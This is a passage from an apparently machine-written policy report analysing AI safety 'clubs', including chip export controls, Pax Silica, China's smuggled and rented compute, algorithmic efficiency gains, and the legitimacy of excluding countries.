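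One of the proposal's authors agreed that this was a good point and that the first version had not addressed it. He suggested that very heavy penalties for members that defected might help, but that governments would ultimately have to be deeply convinced of the danger. It would be difficult to tempt a country whose leaders expected even the best outcome of the race to leave them under permanent American domination. This seems right, but it means that the coalition would depend more on shared beliefs than on penalties, so a change of government in one important member could undo it.

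The same critic objected that a superpower expecting to reach superintelligence within two to five years would put up with enormous economic losses. The author also accepted this, and said the plan includes a right of self-defence for that reason. Economic penalties might still slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. But if the coalition must threaten military action against a nuclear power, it loses most of the appeal of a club, which was supposed to change behaviour without force.

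Middle powers also have a tempting alternative to joining. Forethought advises them to help the United States beat China and to demand access to the best American AI in return. If Washington refused, Forethought says, they should be ready to turn to China, and ultimately to sell China the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to America. A country that took this advice would use its strongest leverage to gain access to AI instead of to secure restraint. Washington could also use such deals to draw members away from the club, since it can offer them access to frontier models.

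The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers should keep trying to get both superpowers to cooperate on safety. It accepts that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing will pull many middle powers towards Silicon Valley first, but suggests they could join as many safety groups as possible.

Middle powers might achieve more by helping to bring about a treaty between the superpowers than by trying to defeat them economically. The leader in the earlier example got no reward from joining a club because it supplied the chips itself. But the real leader depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Suppose the Dutch and Taiwanese governments made continued supply conditional on joining, and that this supply was worth 12 units to the leader. Its $b$ would rise from −3 to 9. It would then join a treaty that also bound its rival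 even if it thought the risks were only half as large, because it would gain 1 unit instead of losing 11. But the threat would have to be believable, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

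## What do existing AI alliances require of their members?

Governments have formed several AI alliances since 2024, and the United States has changed its rules on who may buy AI chips more than once. Governments use some of these arrangements to withhold something valuable and others to ask for safer AI. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What a country must do | What the condition concerns | Who loses access |
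|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Diffusion Framework** (US, January 2025) | A larger allowance of advanced chips | Align export controls, clean energy and technology security with the US | Mostly supply-chain security | Nobody, because the US never enforced it |
| **US chip export rules** (November 2026) | Advanced chips, bought or rented | Keep them from Chinese companies | Supply-chain security | China and other embargoed countries; five more countries now need licences |
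| **Pax Silica** (US-led, December 2025) | Investment, joint projects, easier shipping | Sign a declaration, and perhaps stay out of rival bodies | Supply-chain security and political alignment | No known expulsions |
| **World AI Cooperation Organisation** (China-led, July 2026) | A place in a new international body | Sign the founding agreement | General cooperation on AI | No known refusals |
| **US directive on two AI models** (June 2026) | Use of the models | Nothing a foreign government could do | National security | All foreigners, and in practice all users, for a time |
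| **Call for human control of AI** (September 2026) and **Manchester Compact** (proposed) | Nothing reserved for members | Support common principles | AI safety | Nobody |

### Chips in three tiers

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published a worldwide system for rationing AI chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The framework required a licence to send advanced chips, or the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, to any buyer in any country.

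Exceptions to the licence requirement then divided the world into three groups, according to a news report reposted by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce (2025). The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, still could not buy at all. Most countries fell in between and could buy only up to a cap.

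Only the cap on chip imports worked like a club. Buyers in a capped country could together import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double this to 100,000 by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Data centre operators could also qualify individually for more chips by meeting security conditions, which gave them less reason to press their governments to sign.

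Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the Framework as offering access to those who would accept "safety and security mitigations". In practice, the Framework emphasized security. The Bureau wanted the parameters of the best American models to leave the country only under strict protection, and large groups of chips to go to places where theft or smuggling was unlikely. A government could meet both aims while letting its own companies train dangerous models without testing them. The Bureau did quote a presidential memorandum warning that harm "could occur even without malicious intent", but its controls dealt mainly with who might obtain the technology.

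Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. As a result, nobody knows whether 50,000 extra chips would have persuaded any government to change its policies.

American policy then turned from limiting AI exports to promoting them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to sell allies complete packages of American technology, from chips to finished applications, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes. The packages still had to comply with export controls, but a government that wants to sell as much as possible is in a weak position to impose demanding conditions on its customers.

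### The chip rules in December 2026

The Framework remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed it on 19 November 2026 and introduced new controls. The new rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary AI chips, not only systems far more capable than people.

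Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, including through foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units on the official scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

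The Bureau also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, as well as new limits on the chips they may buy. The export restrictions are an external penalty of the kind Nordhaus describes, and would be serious for many countries. But a country incurs the penalty by letting chips reach China, not by letting its own companies be careless about safety. The rule also drops the Framework's control on exporting model parameters.

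Even China's exclusion is incomplete. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for approving sales of certain chips there. Among other things, total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, sales could not delay American orders, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users. These terms protect American supply and keep chips from particular users, but they do not require Chinese developers to test their models. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* and similar proposals treat such testing as the main purpose of a chip club.

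### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica is the largest American-led AI alliance. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, and said countries were organising around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy for the first time. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven early signatories and describes the aim as competing with China.

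By late June 2026 the alliance had 24 signatories, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Union signed that month, although France had at first opposed joining, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the EU expects stronger supply chains, better coordination with its partners and new opportunities for European business.

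The benefits so far are fairly modest. Members can take part in joint projects and shared investments in AI, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a summit in June, the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced a training programme with Stanford University (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). It also launched Pax Pass, a cargo-checking system meant to speed up shipments of valuable AI equipment, starting in Panama. The ozone fund that helped bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol was several times larger than the $50 million commitment.

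Members promise little in return because the framework is non-binding. It encourages them to coordinate their export controls, and its clearest statement on regulation leans against a safety standard. Alongside the June summit, 35 governments endorsed a declaration on AI opportunity, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

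Governments that join can still regulate AI, however. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and gained the power to enforce its AI Act in August. A member's standing does not depend on how strict its safety rules are, or on whether it has any.

### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China has its own alliance, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance of AI. AsiaOne's report mentions no safety standard that members must meet and no benefit reserved for them.

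Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, when the State Department celebrated it as the first Central Asian member, and then joined the Chinese-led organisation as well. Stanciuc notes that Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals needed to make advanced chips, so Washington would not want to lose it.

In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter to all 35 governments that had endorsed the June declaration, including those that had never joined Pax Silica. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not combine a commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change, and the State Department declined to comment. Neither Stanciuc nor Brookings reports any penalty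 for Kazakhstan.

Nordhaus assumed that countries could not form a second climate club. With two AI alliances, a country can collect benefits from both. The easiest way for either founder to prevent this is to demand exclusive membership. That would be a real condition, but it would concern political alignment, and enforcing it would use up some of the pressure that the founder could otherwise put on members to meet safety standards.

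Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pax Silica is worth 10 units a year to a member and the Chinese-led organisation is worth 4. Enforcing export controls costs the member 3 units. If the member can belong to both, Washington can add a safety standard costing up to 7 units before the member does better by leaving Pax Silica. If Washington also requires the member to give up the Chinese-led organisation, the safety standard can cost at most 3 units.

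Brookings also points out that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover groups that have nothing to do with Beijing, so Japan, South Korea and European countries may wonder whether they can build anything together outside Pax Silica. A safety coalition of middle powers, which would restrict exports to the United States until Washington joined, would surely count as conflicting with American expectations.

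### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a more detailed statement at a Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign.

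The declaration identifies two kinds of things to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). One is sensitive technology, including the software, materials and manufacturing knowledge behind AI. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories want stronger enforcement of the national laws that keep both out of hostile hands. They also plan five working groups, which will cover:

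- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI across the economy;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure hubs for storing and moving goods;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The last group could in principle discuss whether advanced models are safe, but the declaration describes only the dangers of theft, sabotage, economic pressure and dependence on unreliable suppliers. A country could sign the declaration and do nothing about the risk that its own developers lose control of a model.

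The State Department says the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and that any measures depend on later decisions. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

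Singapore's experience suggests that membership is worth less than this implies. On the day Singapore signed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a new Commerce Department chip rule that would require licences for buyers in five countries, including Singapore. The US government evidently decides who may buy chips by its own estimate of where they will end up, regardless of what a country has signed.

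In a working club, Singapore would have known what it had to do to keep its access. The summary of the chip rule describes several penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but it doesn't describe an assessment like the Financial Action Task Force's that Singapore could pass to come off the list. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The working groups might eventually agree on a common test for enforcement, which would give members a clear standard to meet.

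### Access to models can disappear too

In early June 2026 the American government showed that it could withhold AI models as well as chips. It issued an export-control directive, on national security grounds, barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

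When Anthropic switched the models off, it excluded customers faster and more completely than any chip rule has, because they had nothing left. Governments that had found it easy to ignore export controls on hardware then had a reason to worry about the software their companies were using.

The directive was badly designed for changing what other governments do, though. It applied to people from allied countries as well as rivals. A government could not regain access for its citizens by adopting better laws, because the restriction was based on nationality. It also harmed the United States considerably, because American customers lost the models too. A club that wanted to withhold models would need developers to verify each customer's location and a published standard for which countries qualify.

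India raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit later that month. S. Krishnan, the senior official who led its delegation, said the Americans had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*). The assurance matters because a hospital or bank that builds its systems around a foreign model needs to know the model will still be available next month.

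But an unconditional promise of this kind would weaken a safety club, because the club could no longer withdraw the benefit from a member that broke the rules. A better promise would guarantee access for as long as a country meets the standard, with notice and a hearing before anyone ends it. That would protect India from sudden decisions in Washington and still let the club penalize violations.

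Krishnan also said that the Americans were worried about how people could use the models and were considering a way to review them before release. This review comes closer to a safety standard than any of the other American measures, but it would check models, mostly American ones, and would not require anything of India.

### Safety principles that exclude nobody

Governments that do want to discuss safety have invited others to join them rather than penalizing those that don't. In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU backed a call for advanced AI to remain under meaningful human control. *World leaders want AI to remain under human control* (El Khyat, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters. They also want talks about an international institution that could help set common standards for advanced AI. Such an institution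 might one day write an admission standard, but the call creates no enforceable rules and no penalty for countries that ignore it.

Britain hopes to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A certifier could look for disclosure and independent checks, so the compact might require more of its members than a statement of principles does. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, which a chip club is unlikely to do at first. But the G20 works by consensus, and Britain has not proposed cutting anyone off from chips, models or markets.

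Unger found a similar pattern among climate clubs, where governments avoided penalties and tried to attract as many members as possible. This approach may still be the right first step, since a club cannot hold countries to a standard that nobody has written. Wide participation also matters when one careless developer could endanger everyone.

No arrangement yet excludes countries for failing to meet substantive safety conditions. The AI Diffusion Framework came closest in structure, because a government could get more chips by changing its policies, and a future version could include rules for testing frontier AI among those policies. The EU's AI Act imposes substantive safety obligations and can keep a model out of a large market, but it applies to companies instead of governments.

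Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the September call for human control of AI and, two months later, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises to protect the AI supply chain. Neither agreement depends on the other. Because these countries joined both, the gap is not simply between countries that care about safety and countries that control the technology.

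## How much would leak to non-members?

The American chip rules have tested how well suppliers can keep a valuable technology from a country that badly wants it. Although the rules are not a safety club, the results matter for one because a club could leak in two ways. Risky work might move outside if laboratories, researchers or investors left for countries with no safety standard. The benefit the club withholds might also reach non-members, which would give them less reason to join. The second kind of leakage makes the first worse, because a laboratory that moves to a non-member country can do more there if it can get chips.

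The two kinds also threaten different members. The chip importer in the earlier example valued the club's chips at 12 units and its own added safety at 1, and paid 4 to belong. If it could get a fraction $\lambda$ of the chips' value without joining, it would still join as long as

$$12(1 - \lambda) + 1 > 4$$

so the club would keep it until three quarters of the benefit had leaked. The second-placed developer, under a treaty that also bound its rival, would gain 4 units even if the chips were worth nothing to it. But the leader gained only 1 unit from that treaty. If dangerous work continued elsewhere, joining would protect it less, and it would probably stay out.

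### What China has obtained

Analysts measure China's computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up that power from every source, through roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
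| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, who hadn't seen the first estimate, started from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and got almost the same total. Both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the total, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) also puts their share at almost half.

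So the controls have leaked a great deal, but they have not failed. The world's leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. China is also an unusually hard case, because it is rich, it has its own chip industry, and nobody offered it a way to regain access by making its AI safer. Most countries outside a club would have fewer ways to get round its controls.

#### Smuggling

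Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and got 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, which gives 700,000.

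The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI guessed 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

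Customs records give a rough indication of leakage. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, also traced chips through Southeast Asia and through university purchases.

Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled tripled in 2025, when smugglers moved to newer chips and the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported in November 2026 that some analysts put the total at up to 1.5 million chips. That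 is about three times Epoch AI's median estimate through the end of 2025, though the analysts' total may cover a longer period.

Smuggled chips are a worse deal for the buyer than legal ones. In one of Epoch AI's cases, brokers sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million, and in another they sold $50 million worth for $103 million. Nvidia also would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips. A club could therefore still offer cheaper chips, a steady supply and technical support to a country that could already buy smuggled chips.

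#### Renting

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 more through a Japanese provider. Many customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years.

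Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper limit of about 9 million H100-equivalents. She started with the 20 million sold worldwide, then subtracted those in China, those whose owners don't rent them out and those reserved for American laboratories. For a lower limit, she added up the reported deals and got 670,000, which she considers closer to the truth. ChinaTalk estimated about a million, using a simulation based on known projects with an allowance for undiscovered ones.

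Tan's evidence suggests that China can use this rented capacity for large training runs, since Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take too long to travel, but distance matters little if a company trains the whole model in one foreign data centre and sends only the results home.

The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for this trade. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is too early to say how well the rule works. Tan warns that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a training run across several providers.

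Renting is the easiest leak to stop, because the owner keeps the chips and can cut off the customer's access. The owner can also see some of what the customer is doing. A safety club might therefore prefer that outsiders rent chips under supervision rather than smuggle them. But Tan notes that a government can cut off cloud access only once, because the excluded country will then look for chips that nobody else controls.

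### Does exclusion destroy its own leverage?

That warning is one version of a broader objection, which is that the more often a club uses its leverage, the faster it would lose it. A country that loses access to chips has a strong reason to make its own, and once it can, the club can no longer use chips to influence it.

Some evidence supports this. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that American controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they could not rely on another power for critical technology. Beijing has pushed its technology companies to use Chinese chips and showed little enthusiasm for American offers of the H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China because official Nvidia exports paused. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*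 reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, and expects China's AI chips to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028.

The think tank IFP replies that China will favour its own chips whatever the United States does, by using purchasing rules and limiting foreign chips in critical infrastructure. American sales would then add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese production. This is plausible, since China made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing a national goal in 2020, two years before the main chip controls. But the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so American policy had some influence even on that goal.

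Revenue is also a poor guide to independence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Much of that 4% depends on foreign parts:

| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Memory they use |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply |
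| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out during 2026. After that, with only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects it to be 17.5 times as powerful in 2027.

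The shortage also affects Chinese developers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several of them, concluded in May 2026 that a lack of computing power was holding them back. It cited an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

Four years of controls have greatly increased demand for Chinese chips, as the objection predicts, but supply has not kept up, largely because the United States and its allies also restricted chipmaking equipment. Without the most advanced Dutch machines, Huawei's manufacturer probably can't move beyond a 5-nanometre process to denser circuits before 2030. A club that refused to sell chips but sold the machines would create demand for a rival industry and help to build it.

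The delay is temporary. If Chinese memory makers expand as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario allows, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still produce far more, but Huawei's output from that year alone would be at least four times the AI computing power China had from all sources at the end of 2025. For a club worried about a dangerous model, this growth matters more than the gap with Nvidia, which would concern a country competing for customers.

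A safety club might provoke less of this than export controls have, because an excluded country could regain access by meeting the standard. The country would still want some factories of its own, in case the members changed the terms.

### Needing fewer chips

A chip-based club's restrictions would weaken over time even if nobody smuggled a chip or built a factory. Developers keep finding better algorithms, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year. The wiki page *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency for language models doubles about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Doubling every eight months cuts the computing needed by roughly two thirds a year, the same rate Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty.

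Suppose that training a certain dangerous model today would take $C$ chips for a few months, and that the largest project outside the club has $c$ chips. If efficiency doubles every $D$ months, the outsiders can train that model after

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{C}{c}$$

months. With an invented requirement of a million chips today, the delays are:

| Chips in the largest outside project | Efficiency doubles every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
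|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 10 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 125,000 | 15 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 1,000 | 4 years | 7 years | 12 years |

If the project with 125,000 chips also doubled its stock every year, its delay at the middle rate would fall from 24 months to a little over 14.

MIRI points out that chips outside a coalition wear out, so the outsiders' stock should shrink. Gains in training efficiency could more than offset that loss. If half of the chips failed every four years and efficiency doubled every eight months, the remaining chips could do 32 times as much useful training after four years as the full stock could at the start.

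The rate could slow as the easy improvements run out, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. It also depends on what the club allows. If members keep improving their algorithms and the ideas spread, they will erode their own leverage. MIRI, whose draft treaty would ban some of this research, thinks a state with few chips would need many years to make up the difference on its own.

### Models that cross borders without chips

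Anyone who obtains a trained model can skip training, the most expensive step. Anyone can legally download an open-weight model for almost nothing and run it. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. A club that kept its own models closed would therefore be only those months ahead of outsiders, unless it could also persuade the countries that publish open-weight models to stop.

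Models from China, a possible non-member, would currently also leak into the club and reach its citizens. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American hardware abroad helps those models spread. Banning online access to them would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

The cost of running a model is also falling much faster than the cost of training one. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. People can run smaller models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. They can also remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Gomes concludes that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards unsupervised use. This is a good argument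 for letting non-members use safe models, but releasing a dangerous model without controls would be no safer.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing the model itself. American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of copying their models this way. It is uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains, and the companies making the accusation have a commercial interest in the answer.

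The answer would affect how much a club could gain by guarding its models. Blocking suspicious customers might widen the gap considerably if distillation is the main cause, but it would achieve much less if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a club would keep supplying new material if it continued to release better models, but not if it halted development.

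### Laboratories and researchers that leave

No strict club exists, so nobody has measured how much AI development one would drive abroad. MIRI argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a few of them moving to a non-member could help it disproportionately. Companies could also open secret laboratories abroad, or lobby their governments not to join because foreign competitors had lower costs.

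Trade offers an imperfect comparison. China Focus cites a study of Japanese multinationals in China from 2012 to 2022, in which 81% took some step to reduce their risk but only about a fifth pulled out. About 43% expanded in other countries without changing their Chinese operations. An AI company facing a strict standard might similarly keep its headquarters and most of its staff in place and quietly do its riskiest work elsewhere.

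Few factories moved to avoid the ozone treaty's rules, because nearly every country had joined. Chips could give an AI club similar protection while its membership was still small, because researchers who move to a non-member can take their knowledge but not a data centre. This protection weakens as chips reach non-members and algorithms improve.

For this reason, MIRI would apply the rules to people as well as hardware. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research in any country, and researchers who broke the rules abroad would risk arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, so a non-member would have to offer more to hire them. These bans would be much easier to enforce against a company with offices in member countries than against a researcher who never planned to return.

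### How much leakage is too much?

A club that wants time, perhaps to develop better safety methods or inspections, can tolerate quite a lot of leakage. In the formula above, doubling the number of chips in the largest outside project shortens the time gained by one doubling period, or about eight months at the middle rate, and halving the number adds the same amount. A club with some smuggling would still be worth having if its members had a use for the months it gained them.

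Where smuggled chips end up matters more than how many there are. Ten thousand in one building could support a serious training run, but the same number spread among a hundred universities and small companies probably could not, at least until training over slow connections improves. Inspectors with limited resources should therefore look for large clusters before tracing individual chips.

A club that aims to gain time could also allow developers to release open-weight models, provided the models' capabilities were well below the most dangerous level. But if a released model turned out to be dangerous, the release could not be undone, whereas smuggled chips eventually wear out.

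If the aim is to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence, almost no leakage is tolerable. As long as efficiency keeps improving, $T$ is finite for any outside project, even one with a thousand chips. MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot eliminate the risk, so it supplements its chip controls with intelligence gathering, limits on research and, as a last resort, sabotage. Its draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100s in one place unmonitored. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled to China to make up about 41,000 groups of that size.

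For either aim, China's membership matters most. Epoch AI says the smuggled chips alone are comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American laboratory, at the end of 2025. If the Chinese government gathered the country's chips into one project, it could already train at the scale of a leading American company. A chip club without China could limit how many such projects China ran and how widely it used the results, but it could not rely on a chip shortage to prevent the first one.

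## Is it legitimate for a club to set the terms for everyone?

Even if a club leaked very little, a few governments would still be deciding who may buy advanced chips and what everyone else must do to get them. Whether they would have the right to do this is a moral question with practical consequences. A government that thinks the rules are unfair has little reason to stop smugglers, and may leave the club as soon as it can get chips elsewhere.

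People might accept a rule because they had a say in it or because it protects them. Falkner (2016), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, judges climate clubs by both standards, which political scientists call input and output legitimacy. The UN climate talks include nearly every country and decide by consensus, so their procedure is hard to fault. But Falkner (2015), an earlier version of the article, noted that they had failed to bring emissions down. A club promises better results but gives fewer countries a say.

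Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a more detailed test. (This Buchanan is the philosopher Allen Buchanan, not the economist behind club theory.) For them, a legitimate institution has the right to make rules and to attach costs or benefits to keeping them, which is what an AI club would do. They would ask whether:

- democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it;
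- it avoids persistent violations of basic human rights;
- it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better;
- it does what it claims to do;
- outsiders can get enough information to check all this and to challenge its rules and aims.

Buchanan and Keohane deliberately ask for less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions that work.

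They also think a government's consent shows less than it seems to. A poor democracy that joins the World Trade Organization has hardly made a free choice, since staying out would do it so much harm. The same would be true of an AI club. The more a country needs the chips withheld from non-members, the better the club works, but the less the country's signature shows that it considers the rules fair.

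### Who has been left out

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. These included the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
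| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Only G7 members had taken part in all seven initiatives, which was inevitable because one of them was a G7 statement. The count also left out regional agreements and the UN's own work. Countries lost little by being absent from most of the initiatives, since these produced only principles or declarations, but they would lose much more by being absent when a club wrote the conditions for buying chips.

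In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies that the advisory body had recommended, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia (United Nations, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, so most of the 118 must have attended.

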